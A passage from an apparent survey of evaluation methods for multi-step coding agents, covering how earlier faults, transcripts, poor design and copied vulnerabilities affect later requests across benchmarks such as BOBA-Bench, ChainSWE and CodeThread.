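Differences in difficulty between chains can make open faults appear to cause later failures even when they don't. Suppose the agent fails 10% of requests in 1,000 easy chains and 45% in 1,000 hard chains, whatever happened before. Every chain starts with one open fault, each failure adds another, and the agent never repairs any. After one request, 1,450 chains have one open fault and 550 have two. The agent then fails the next request in 23% of the chains with one open fault and 39% of those with two, because most of the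 chains with two are hard. The odds ratio is about 2.1, although open faults have no effect on the failure rate within either the easy or the hard chains.

The same caution applies to the main BOBA-Bench runs, where ten agents had a new failure on 6.6% of requests when the code had no earlier failures and on 15.8% when it had some. The runs also include few requests at the highest fault counts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, received only 27 requests with four open faults.

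A controlled version of this experiment would start from a single state with two separate faults. The evaluator would repair both, one or neither, then give the agent the same request on each version. If the two faults together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, that would be evidence that mistakes make one another worse.

### When the developers' code does not fit the agent's design

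Replacing the agent's code with the developers' removes the fault but also the agent's design. Peng and colleagues warn about this mismatch. In code_search, for example, an agent might write a separate module for each language, while the reference program uses a single table of language settings. Both designs can pass every test of request 2.

The mismatch could favour either side. The developers' next change was made for their own code, so it may need less work there, but the agent may find code in its own style easier to extend. In BOBA-Bench, these influences seem small on average, since agents did only about 1 point worse on their own verified code than on the developers'. The design alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 15- and 19-point differences for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. This is less certain for Fable 5, which did 2.3 points worse on its own verified code and had a matched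 difference of only 8.7 points.

An evaluator can also build a sound state that stays closer to the agent's code:

- **Run the missed request again.** Start from the code the agent had before request *k* and repeat the request until one attempt passes. The passing and failing versions then share everything the agent wrote earlier. This works only for requests that the agent sometimes gets right.
- **Repair the fault by hand.** Change as little as possible and leave the rest of the agent's program alone. For the wrong end positions, this might take one line. For a feature that the agent left half-built, the repair could be so large that it amounts to a new design.
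- **Put the fault into the developers' code.** This keeps the design constant and gives the evaluator full control over the fault. But an artificial fault may be easier to notice than one that an agent overlooked, and the result describes the developers' design rather than the agent's.

Peng and colleagues treat a full reset and a repair of the agent's own code as interventions that measure different things. A full reset shows how much better the agent would have done if the developers had written all the code so far. A repair shows how much one mistake worsened the agent's results, which is closer to the carry-over effect. An evaluator should choose between them before the runs begin and report that choice with the result.

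## Telling mistakes in the code from mistakes in the conversation

An agent's earlier mistake can persist in the files it left behind or in the transcript, the full text of the conversation so far. The transcript includes the model's earlier reasoning, commands and reports, which it reads before taking the next step. The BOBA-Bench comparison in the previous section changed both the files and the transcript, because agents on broken code continued the old conversation while agents on the developers' code started a new one. If the transcript causes the harm, starting a new conversation is an easy fix, but if the files cause it, someone has to find and repair the fault.

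In code_search, the agent that misread the end position of a match leaves its faulty position code in the program. If the conversation continues, the transcript also contains the agent's argument for its reading of the specification and its report that all tests passed. At request 2, an agent that has only the files might copy the faulty convention from the existing code. An agent that still has the transcript but works on a corrected program might bring the error back because it trusts its old argument.

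A new conversation doesn't remove every trace of the old reasoning, because comments, test files and commit messages stay in the repository. In the cleo chain described earlier, GPT-5.6 had no memory of request 8, but it read about its own change in the project's history. An evaluator has to decide whether such notes count as code or as conversation, and then treat them the same way in every run.

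### The two-by-two design

To separate the two routes, an evaluator issues the same request under four conditions:

| | New conversation | Conversation in which the agent made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sound code | Ordinary difficulty only | Harm from the transcript |
| Broken code | Harm from the files | Harm from both |

If *F* is the share of attempts that fail a new test, then:

*effect of the code = F(broken code, new conversation) − F(sound code, new conversation)*

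*effect of the conversation = F(sound code, old conversation) − F(sound code, new conversation)*

The remaining cell shows whether the two effects simply add up. If the old conversation raises the failure rate by 2 points on sound code but by 10 on broken code, the effects reinforce each other, perhaps because the agent reads in the transcript that the faulty lines passed their tests.

An old conversation also differs from a new one in ways that have nothing to do with mistakes. It is longer, which can distract a model, and it contains useful information, such as the names of helper functions. A complete design therefore needs a third column, with a conversation of similar length in which the agent got the earlier request right.

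Published studies cover some of these combinations better than others. FeatureArc keeps one conversation throughout, so its results combine the effects of mistakes in the code and mistakes in the conversation. ChainSWE tests corrected code with new conversations, and the agent's own code with both new and continued conversations. Correct code with a conversation that contains mistakes is the hardest combination to test, because the transcript then contradicts the files.

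### Self-conditioning in a running sum

The clearest evidence that a transcript alone can worsen a model's performance comes from a task with no files. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and prints the new total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best of the first seven tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

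A total that is wrong at turn 10 stays wrong at turn 11, even if the model adds correctly. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn only on whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, much as the new-failure rule ignores inherited failures. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the turns went on.

Accuracy could be falling because the transcript is getting longer or because it contains errors. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and set the share that were wrong. They compared accuracy at turn 100, so that the length was about the same in every condition. After a history without errors, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, probably because of the longer transcript. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning,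 meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when it can see its own earlier ones.

Using a larger model helped with length but not with errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each at least several times the size of Qwen3-32B, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but all three lost accuracy as the share of errors rose. This may be because a language model tends to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

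The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, so they were presumably adding up the numbers again from the start. Ordinary models asked to write out their steps still became less accurate as the share of wrong earlier answers rose.

Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first made the model recheck its last total before each turn. This helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check. The second remedy, showing the model only its most recent turns, worked better, and Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it saw fewer turns. But this remedy suits a running sum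 especially well because the last total contains everything the model needs, whereas a coding agent may need a specification from ten requests ago.

The researchers also read annotated failures from three benchmarks for more realistic agent tasks, such as online shopping, and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This estimate starts from failures, like the labels of inherited defects in FeatureArc, so it can't show how many would have happened after a clean history.

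### Separating the parts of a long task

A single accuracy figure per turn can mix several abilities. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored them separately in a 400-step task, using mainly Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning turned off. For each record in a list, the model prints a running count, a code and the sum of two numbers. If the code has appeared before, the model has to mark the record as a duplicate instead of giving the code and the sum.

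Over 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, and its error rate on codes and sums changed little. Its chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Self-conditioning probably doesn't explain all of that rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the transcript, the rate still rose from 0.1% to 1.3%. The second figure is based on only five errors, though a repeat on another machine gave nearly the same result. A long history seems able to raise the error rate even when it contains no mistakes, for instance because the model has more codes to remember, some from hundreds of steps back.

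Serval then planted an error at about step 100 by adding 10 to the count in the model's latest recorded answer and changing nothing else. In all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a line with the correct count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, irrelevant text before each message caused counting errors in 15 runs, and each of these runs received one reminder after its first error. Five runs never returned to the correct count, four recovered but later made another error, and only four recovered and stayed correct to the end.

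The planted count shows a different effect from self-conditioning, which is the stronger claim that earlier errors make new ones more likely. Each new count was one more than the last, so the model carried the old mistake forward without making a new one. In a coding benchmark this would be an inherited failure, and it would not be counted under the new-failure rule.

### The same question in real repositories

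In ChainSWE, Jin and colleagues tested the effect of carrying the conversation over from one bug to the next. Agents working on their own accumulating code fixed 36.9% of bugs when the conversation carried over and 36.5% when each bug started a new one. Keeping the conversation hardly changed the average, whereas correcting the code had raised it considerably.

For six of the seven models, keeping the conversation changed the success rate by no more than about two points on average. GPT-5.5 was the exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%. Its whole gain came from the two setups that summarise older text or leave file editing to helper agents. In the setup that keeps the full text, its success rate fell slightly, from 49.0% to 47.4%.

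Jin and colleagues suggest that memory rarely helps because the damage is already in the repository, where a longer conversation cannot undo it. This does not explain why memory also showed no harm. Its benefits and harms may have cancelled out. The comparison also includes many conversations without a mistake, since agents fixed more than half of the first bugs.

BOBA-Bench looks only at conversations that contain a mistake. After a silent miss, Cuadron and Gupta either continued the old conversation or opened a new one on exactly the same broken code, and then issued the next request. The new conversation changed the failure rate by these amounts:

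| Model | Change in failure with a new conversation, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | +4.1 | 0.7 to 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.4 | −1.9 to 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | −1.2 | −5.1 to 2.5 |

A positive number means that agents failed more often without the old conversation. If rereading their own mistaken reasoning did serious harm, all three numbers should be clearly negative. The number for Fable 5 is positive, and the data for the other two models are compatible with no effect.

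These figures show that the old conversation did not inflate the difference between broken code and the developers' code in the previous section's matched comparison, for either Fable 5 or Kimi K3. For Fable 5, it probably made the difference look smaller. Adding 4.1 points to the earlier estimate of 8.7 gives a difference of about 13 points with new conversations on both sides, although the reasoning settings still differed.

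With some additions, the BOBA-Bench experiments give at least a rough number for every cell of the two-by-two design. The table shows how often agents failed the next request's own tests:

| Model | Broken code, old conversation | Broken code, new conversation | Sound code, old conversation | Sound code, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 21.8% | about 26% | 5.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | not run | 5.1% | 13.5% |
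| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | about 25% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.4% | about 29% | 12.4% | not run |

The two columns for sound code are not directly comparable. In the new conversations, agents worked on the developers' code, while in the old ones they worked on their own code, which they had repaired after a message that it had failed verification. The old transcripts therefore contain both the mistake and its correction. The column for old conversations also covers only the 29% to 45% of misses that the agents repaired, which probably came from easier requests, so its low failure rates don't show that an old conversation helps. But those rates were similar to the rates after a request that had passed the first time, which suggests that a mistake does little damage once the agent has corrected it.

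The experiment with new conversations counts only failures of the new request's own tests, so it can't show whether an old conversation helps an agent avoid regressions.

### Why the running sum and the repositories differ

In the running sum, the previous total exists only in the transcript, so the model has to reuse it or add everything up again. Besides reading the transcript, a coding agent can open the files and run the program, and it can still do both in a new conversation.

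Reasoning may explain even more. Cuadron and Gupta ran their agents at high reasoning settings, and Jin and colleagues used medium settings for the models that can reason. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task, which would predict a small effect in both benchmarks. An evaluator could check this by repeating the BOBA-Bench comparison with reasoning turned off.

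The mistakes also differ in how visible they are to the model. A hundred nearly identical lines with many wrong totals form a strong pattern, and the model could in principle check each total against the dictionary. Silent misses are rare and scattered through long stretches of varied work. They usually look like successes in the transcript, with passing tests and a confident final report, so a model that imitates the quality of its earlier work would have little visibly bad work to imitate.

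Finally, a coding transcript contains more useful knowledge. The BOBA-Bench test removes this knowledge along with the mistaken reasoning, so it measures the net effect of losing both. A net effect near zero could mean that neither matters much, or that both matter and their effects cancel out.

### Planting a mistake on purpose

Mistakes that agents make on their own differ from run to run and occur mostly at hard requests. An evaluator who plants a chosen mistake in a random half of the runs avoids both problems and knows exactly what changed. The evaluator can also plant the mistake in only the code or only the conversation. In code_search, for example, the evaluator could put the wrong end position into a passing program, or leave the program alone and write the wrong convention into the transcript.

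In *Poison Valleys*, Skarich (2026) gave each model a faulty program, a bug report, an explanation of the bug and a plan for the repair. The model returned new code in a single reply. Skarich kept the program the same within each task but sometimes planted a plausible but false idea in the explanation, the plan or both.

One task involved a queue stored on disk that must claim several items together or none at all. A false explanation was that putting each item back after an error works as well as undoing the whole operation. The matching false plan was for the model to write back each item's old status one by one. The other task was a search for shortest routes in which the starting point determines which roads are open.

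| Task | Failed with the false idea in the explanation | Failed with the false idea in the plan | Difference with the same mix of models and misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 21.9% | 54.7% | 32.2 points |
| Shortest routes | 53.4% | 83.0% | 28.9 points |

When the plan was already false, a false explanation added only 6.3 and 2.2 points. The same misconception therefore did much more harm once it had become a decision about the code. By analogy, a retained conversation may be more dangerous if it ends with a wrong plan for the next step than if it contains a wrong theory that nobody acted on.

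The comparison is uneven, though, because models given a false explanation also had a correct plan they could follow. A plan in the prompt is also close to an order, and Skarich notes that the experiment records what a model received, not what it believed. A model that carries out someone else's bad plan would not necessarily be misled by its own.

Another experiment comes closer to the difficult cell, sound code with misleading text. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) took 27 small Python tasks and froze one wrong and one correct program for each. They had two models revise every program once, with five attempts per condition. Freezing the programs prevents a selection problem. If the models had worked freely, only some runs would have reached a correct program, and the feedback would have influenced which ones.

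For the correct programs, the models received either an up-to-date test report or an old one that listed the failures of the wrong version. The larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, broke 4 of 135 correct programs with the up-to-date report and 34 with the old one. One correct program was a cipher that shifts each letter by four places. When the smaller model received the old report, which came from a version that shifted letters by 12, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five attempts.

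Part of this harm was unrelated to the report's content, since neutral filler text of the same length led the larger model to break 17 programs. After correction for multiple comparisons, the 22-point difference between the old and up-to-date reports was statistically significant, but the 12.6-point difference between the old report and the filler was not.

The wrong starting programs are less relevant here because the models' only job in every condition was to revise the program, even in the half where they saw no test results for it. An agent with a silent miss has already moved on to another request.

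### What a planted mistake may not represent

An agent's own unnoticed mistake has already survived the agent's checks, whereas a planted mistake hasn't been through them. The agent's tests are often based on the same misreading that caused the mistake. If an evaluator plants the wrong end position in a program whose tests expect the right one, the first test run exposes it. To make the planted mistake realistic, the evaluator would have to change those tests too.

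Planted mistakes also tend to be wrong statements or wrong lines of code, whereas agents often leave something out, as in the ChainSWE failures. The size of the measured effect depends on which faults the evaluator picks, so an average over ten invented faults is weak evidence of how much an agent's usual faults affect its later work.

Text that the model did not write can itself cause problems. In one version of the running-sum task, models wrote out their steps, which no longer matched the answers after the answers were altered. Sinha and colleagues replaced the steps with matching ones generated by a program, and the effect remained. Fabricating hours of a coding agent's reasoning would be much harder.

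Reusing real mistakes avoids most of these problems. As described in the previous section, an evaluator can repeat a request from the same code until one attempt passes and another ends in a silent miss. The next request can start from either program, with either transcript or none, so the agent's own work fills all six cells of the design, including the third column. In two of the six cells, however, the transcript describes edits that are not in the files, and an agent that notices may start checking code it would otherwise have trusted.

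## Measuring the cost of code that works but is badly designed

The carry-over effect doesn't include the harm from bad design, such as the four copies of the match record in GPT-5.2-Codex's solution to code_search. Evaluators have tried to measure that harm by scoring the structure of the code after every request, which takes little effort but doesn't show whether anybody will have trouble with the code later. They have also given an agent the same request on two working programs, usually one written by an agent and one by human developers, and compared how often it succeeded on each.

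### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues score structure with two numbers. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), a standard count of the separate paths through a function, which is one plus the number of decisions such as *if* statements and loops. Each function then gets a mass that also reflects its length in source lines (SLOC):

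*mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)*

*erosion = (mass of all functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)*

The square root makes complexity count for more than length. Suppose a small version of code_search has three functions:

| Function | CC | Source lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| find_matches | 15 | 100 | 15 × 10 = 150 |
| load_rules | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| print_match | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

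Only find_matches exceeds the CC limit of 10, so erosion is 150/200, or 0.75. If the agent split that function into two with a CC of 8 each, erosion would drop to zero, even if the split was arbitrary and made the program no easier to follow. Adding unrelated small functions with a total mass of 50 would lower erosion to 0.60 while leaving find_matches unchanged. The score is therefore more useful as an average over many programs than for judging a single program.

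Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

*verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)*

Orlanski and colleagues measure verbosity as the share of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated. They wrote 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once, so a 200-line program with 50 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated lines, 10 of which are both, has a verbosity of 80/200, or 0.40.

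Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Most of the growth in verbosity came from copying, since duplication rose by 96% while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

Opus 4.7's work on forge, a chain of eight requests, shows how this happens. At request 1, the main function had 38 lines and used a standard Python library to read command-line options. By request 8, it had 240 lines, its CC had risen from 13 to 92, and it read the options itself. Users can write an option as "--role admin" or "--role=admin", and the function had a separate branch for each form. It repeated that pair of branches for seven options, although one small helper function could have handled them all.

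### Human repositories as a yardstick

Human programs also tend to get messier as they grow, so Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
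| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |
| Share with rising verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |

Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. One of them, Hugging Face's transformers library, has a verbosity score of 0.451 because it keeps a separate file for each family of models, so a high score can also result from a deliberate design choice.

The growth rates are harder to compare because a step means different things in the two columns. An agent's step is a whole new specification, which can add a large part of the program, while a human repository's step is the gap between two sampled commits, which may be a day or a year. The shares in the last two rows don't depend on step size and are closer between the two columns, especially for verbosity. The programs also differ, since the agents wrote new command-line tools and small services, while many of the human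 repositories are mature libraries.

It is also unclear how well the scores track what programmers value. Average erosion was 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub and 0.37 in major projects with at least 10,000.

### Cleaner code did not pass more tests

Orlanski and colleagues tried to improve the code with better prompts. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they told the agent to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting, single-use variables and unusual defensive checks. The table shows its effect compared with the basic prompt:

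| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Requests passed strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

A second prompt, which told the agent to plan first and tidy up at the end, had a similar but smaller effect on the code. Both prompts improved the code's starting quality but didn't slow its decline. On average, quality kept falling by about 1.3 percentage points per request, and only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because the prompts warn against several of the things used to calculate the scores.

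The anti-slop prompt cut erosion by a third to a half, but strict success fell by 2.4 points on average. If eroded code caused many later failures, the agents should have passed more requests. This is only weak evidence that design doesn't matter, because the prompt changed more than the design. Many hidden tests check how the program handles errors, and an agent that avoids defensive checks because of the prompt may fail them for that reason alone.

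Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether erosion predicts the pass rate and cost of the next request. Its correlation with pass rate was −0.018, which is practically zero, and its correlation with cost was 0.167. The number of lines predicted both better, at −0.212 and 0.502. Bad structure may therefore make later work somewhat more expensive without making it more likely to fail. But larger programs also come later in a chain, when the requests may be harder, so these correlations don't show what causes the extra cost.

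### Agents that rewrite their own functions

Duplication across requests is easier to interpret if the evaluator knows which existing functions the agent could have used. RepoReuse, the benchmark introduced in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, provides this information for 75 chains of five requests on five Python libraries. Each request is for a new file with three functions. From request 2 on, the reference solution calls an average of 2.4 functions from earlier requests in the chain and 1.9 that were already in the library. The reuse rate is the share of those functions that the agent's code also calls.

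The researchers tested four models in two harnesses. On average, agents' reuse of their own functions fell from 83.9% at request 2 to 69.1% at request 5, while pass rates barely changed. Reuse fell even though each request listed the names and behaviour of everything the agent had written before, and agents opened the source of at least 98.9% of the relevant functions.

At request 4, for example, one agent wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups. Request 5 needed the same operation. The agent read its earlier function in full, then wrote the logic again in a file of 262 lines. Its version passed all ten tests. The reference solution called the existing function and was 68 lines long.

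The benchmark also counts chains in which the agent has, at least once so far, rewritten an existing function instead of calling it. Their share rose from 13.8% after request 1 to 50.8% after request 5. Accumulation alone would produce about the same rise. If every request had the same 13.8% chance of such a rewrite, 52% of chains (1 − 0.862⁵) would contain one after five requests. The fall in the reuse rate is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because that rate is measured separately for each request. However, the right function also becomes harder to pick out as the list of earlier functions grows from three at request 2 to twelve at request 5.

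Avoiding an old function may sometimes be sensible, because calling a faulty function brings its fault into the new code. Agents passed all the tests on only 28% to 72% of requests, depending on the model and harness, so many of their earlier functions contained faults.

In a further experiment with Qwen3.7-plus, the researchers varied the information about earlier work included in the request. The model reused 67.8% of its own relevant functions when given the list of functions, compared with 30.0% when given no information and 29.2% when given the full source code. Unlike the source code, the list came with explicit encouragement to reuse the functions, so the format may not fully explain the difference in reuse. Yet the share of requests that passed every test stayed between 27.7% and 30.4% in all three conditions.

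Duplication had little chance to cause failures in this benchmark, because each request adds a new file and forbids changes to existing ones. Duplicated code usually causes harm when someone fixes one copy and forgets the other. To measure that harm, an evaluator would need a later request that changes behaviour the agent has implemented twice.

### The same issue on human code and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured the difficulty of building on agent code directly. Their method, CodeThread, turns a task from an existing benchmark into two steps:

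1. Take the project as it stood before the developers resolved a known issue. Empty the functions to be rewritten, leaving only their names and parameters.
2. Have an agent write the missing code from a description.
3. Keep the result only if it passes all tests of existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the known issue.
4. Have the same model resolve the issue once on its own version and once on the developers' version.

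Both versions pass the available tests, so a difference in step 4 should reflect how easy the code is to build on. Patel and colleagues ran four models on tasks from four benchmarks. The models did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, better in three and the same in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The largest gain was 6.2 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on FeatBench, but this is a difference of one task out of only 16.

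Pooling the 406 tasks that all four models attempted gives a steadier picture. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Model | Solved on the developers' code | Solved on its own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 |

The average drop is about 5.5 points. Patel and colleagues ran each version only once, so many individual results are due to chance. Across all tasks, the two versions gave different outcomes 454 times, and the developers' code did better in 64% of those cases. Chance alone would give about 50%, so the effect is probably real, at least for the three models other than GPT-5.

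### What CodeThread's gap consists of

Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted which version would succeed. Cyclomatic complexity, length and two other standard measures of the agent's first-step code had no significant association with the outcome. Differences in input checks or error handling did have one, and the odds that only the developers' version would succeed were 1.83 times as high when the agent's version differed from theirs in this way. For example, an agent might make a function continue with an empty value where the original raised an error. The full statistical model explained little of the variation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.069.

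A language model also examined 262 cases in which the agent's code differed meaningfully from the developers' and only the developers' version led to success. It attributed the failed test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%) and classified the failure as unrelated in most of the others.

Quietly accepting bad input is more like an unnoticed fault than a bad design. The existing tests didn't cover that behaviour, so the code passed, and the next issue exposed the difference. So at least part of CodeThread's gap comes from faults the tests missed, even though the experiment compares only working programs.

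The experiment also gives agents little room to design badly. On average, they rewrite three or four functions in a project that humans designed, with names and parameters already fixed. In the example Patel and colleagues print, the description even lists the implementation steps. Unlike in code_search, agents cannot choose a poor structure for the whole program, so it is not surprising that structural measures explain so little.

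### Verified agent code in BOBA-Bench

Cuadron and Gupta compared agents' code with developers' code at a larger scale, using agent code that had passed the hidden tests after retries. After 4, 9 or 14 requests, the same model attempted the next request eight times on its own code and eight times on the developers' code. Each of the eleven models did this at about 300 points in the chains.

Models' success rates on agent code ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher than on human code, and averaged about 1 point lower. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for three models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2), all of which did worse on their own code.

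If bad design built up over a chain, the gap should widen with the number of requests. It showed no sign of widening for the first five models that Cuadron and Gupta tested, averaging about −0.8 points after 4 requests and about +0.1 after 14. However, the intervals after 14 requests are wide, and the chains in which an agent still has passing code by then are probably the easier ones.

Even the largest gap, 3.6 points, is small compared with the 9 to 19 points lost to a silent miss. This suggests that undetected faults, rather than bad design, are the main source of damage in BOBA-Bench.

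### How far the two results disagree

Success rates dropped by 5.5 points in CodeThread and about 1 point in BOBA-Bench, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. In CodeThread, models failed 49% of issues on human code and 54% on agent code. In BOBA-Bench, they failed only 5.7% and 6.8%. The odds of failing rose by about a quarter in CodeThread and about a fifth in BOBA-Bench, so the results nearly agree by this measure. Both increases are small compared with the effect of a silent miss, which multiplied the odds by 1.9 to 5.6 in the matched comparison on BOBA-Bench.

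The low failure rates also limit what BOBA-Bench can detect. Depending on the model, all sixteen attempts succeeded at 72% to 91% of the points tested. A bad design may have made the requests at those points slower or more expensive to complete, but the success rate could not show it.

Several other differences affect how far each result applies:

- **Dependence on the agent's code.** In CodeThread, the issue concerns the code that the agent has just rewritten. In BOBA-Bench, more than a quarter of later requests use nothing that an earlier request introduced, which dilutes any effect of design.
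- **Project size.** The median BOBA-Bench repository has 424 lines of code when its first chain starts, and a small program stays manageable even if its design is poor. CodeThread uses larger, established projects, and its biggest drop was on the benchmark with the most extensive edits.
- **Model generation.** CodeThread tested older models, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to MiniMax M2.5. Newer models may write code that is easier to extend, but the pattern isn't consistent. GPT-5 already showed no overall gap, while the much newer Claude Opus 5 had the largest one in BOBA-Bench.
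- **Number of runs.** CodeThread's single attempts make its individual figures unreliable, but they don't favour either version. Eight attempts per version make BOBA-Bench's small gaps more credible.

Selection is a more serious problem. BOBA-Bench's comparison leaves out the 29% to 46% of projects in which retrying never produced passing code. If an agent's worst designs tend to come with faults, this excludes them. The 1-point gap therefore describes code that has passed a thorough outside check. CodeThread's filter also removes many tasks, leaving only 186 to 233 of 441 suitable tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, depending on the model.

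The hidden tests can also favour the developers' code. CodeThread keeps the original tests, so its gap may include failures of the kind that led Cuadron and Gupta to drop 14 chains. If some of the failures in those chains came from bad design, though, dropping the chains made BOBA-Bench's gap too small.

None of these studies changed only the design. An evaluator could do so by restructuring one passing program without altering its behaviour. In code_search, this might mean merging the four copies of the match record into a single function. The evaluator would check that both versions give the same output on many inputs, including invalid ones, then ask the agent to change the output format, running this task several times on each version. The comparison should include the agent's time and cost as well as its success rate.

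### Flaws that spread by imitation

Working code can also do harm because an agent usually reads similar code before writing its own, and it may copy a flaw that no functional test detects. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with security vulnerabilities in two experiments.

In the first, agents had to write a new web application in a folder that contained up to five other applications, none of which the new one depended on. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing application, both of which worked, and also ran the tasks with no other applications in the folder. An attempt succeeded only if the new application worked and withstood a set of attacks. Three agents attempted each of the 96 tasks three times per condition.

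Insecure neighbours lowered success by 3.4 points on average compared with no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. With 288 attempts per agent in each condition, a change of 2 to 5 points could be chance for any single agent, but all three agents did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones.

The second experiment used 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred. The researchers removed the code at each place and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. The experiment had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check and one where it did not. The agent's code succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old error no longer did.

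All five agents did much worse when the similar code nearby was insecure. Their success rates were 35.4 percentage points lower on average, with gaps ranging from 25 points to 49 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%. The study had no neutral condition, so the gap combines the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones. The researchers also chose the 20 places because they had similar code nearby, so they aren't typical of a project.

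Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's style, the gaps in the C and C++ tasks grew to between 39 and 55 points. A warning about copying bugs or a general reminder about security shrank them to between 11 and 32. In the web tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so the agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general rather than picking out the good parts.

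The agents were mainly copying specific patterns. The neighbours' vulnerabilities had little consistent effect when they were of a kind that could not occur in the new application. When asked to explain their vulnerable C and C++ code, agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project with a similar flaw. Such explanations may not reveal the real cause, but here they fit the difference between the two versions. Lack of knowledge was often not the problem, since agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review the code they had just written.

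These experiments cover a single request, and the flawed examples came from the researchers or the project's developers rather than from the agent. But they show how an agent could spread its own mistake, such as the wrong end position in code_search, by copying it into new code, even if the new code never runs the old code. Fixing the original would then leave the copy wrong.

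## Testing whether the agent notices and repairs its earlier mistakes

An earlier mistake can harm a later request only if it is still in the code when that request arrives. To remove it deliberately, the agent first has to notice that something is wrong and then has to repair it. If *a* is the chance that the agent notices an old mistake while working on the next request, and *r* is the chance that it repairs a mistake it has noticed, then:

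*chance that the mistake survives the next request = 1 − a × r*

An evaluator who measures only how often mistakes survive can't tell whether the agent rarely notices its mistakes or rarely repairs the ones it notices. An agent that doesn't notice its mistakes needs an outside check, whereas one that can't repair them needs better information or a stronger model.

In FeatureArc, agents noticed about 5% of their earlier failures and repaired 68% of those, so about 96.5% survived the next stage. Repairing every failure they noticed would have lowered that only to 95%, while noticing every failure and repairing them at the same rate would have lowered it to 32%. The 32% is probably too optimistic, because the failures they noticed were likely the obvious ones.

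The formula leaves out accidental repairs, such as an agent adding the forgotten .hxx extension while listing extensions for other languages. In BOBA-Bench, 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed at some request passed again later, usually within one or two requests. The test results can't show how many of those repairs were deliberate, so measuring *a* requires reading what the agent did.

### Looking for signs of noticing in the transcripts

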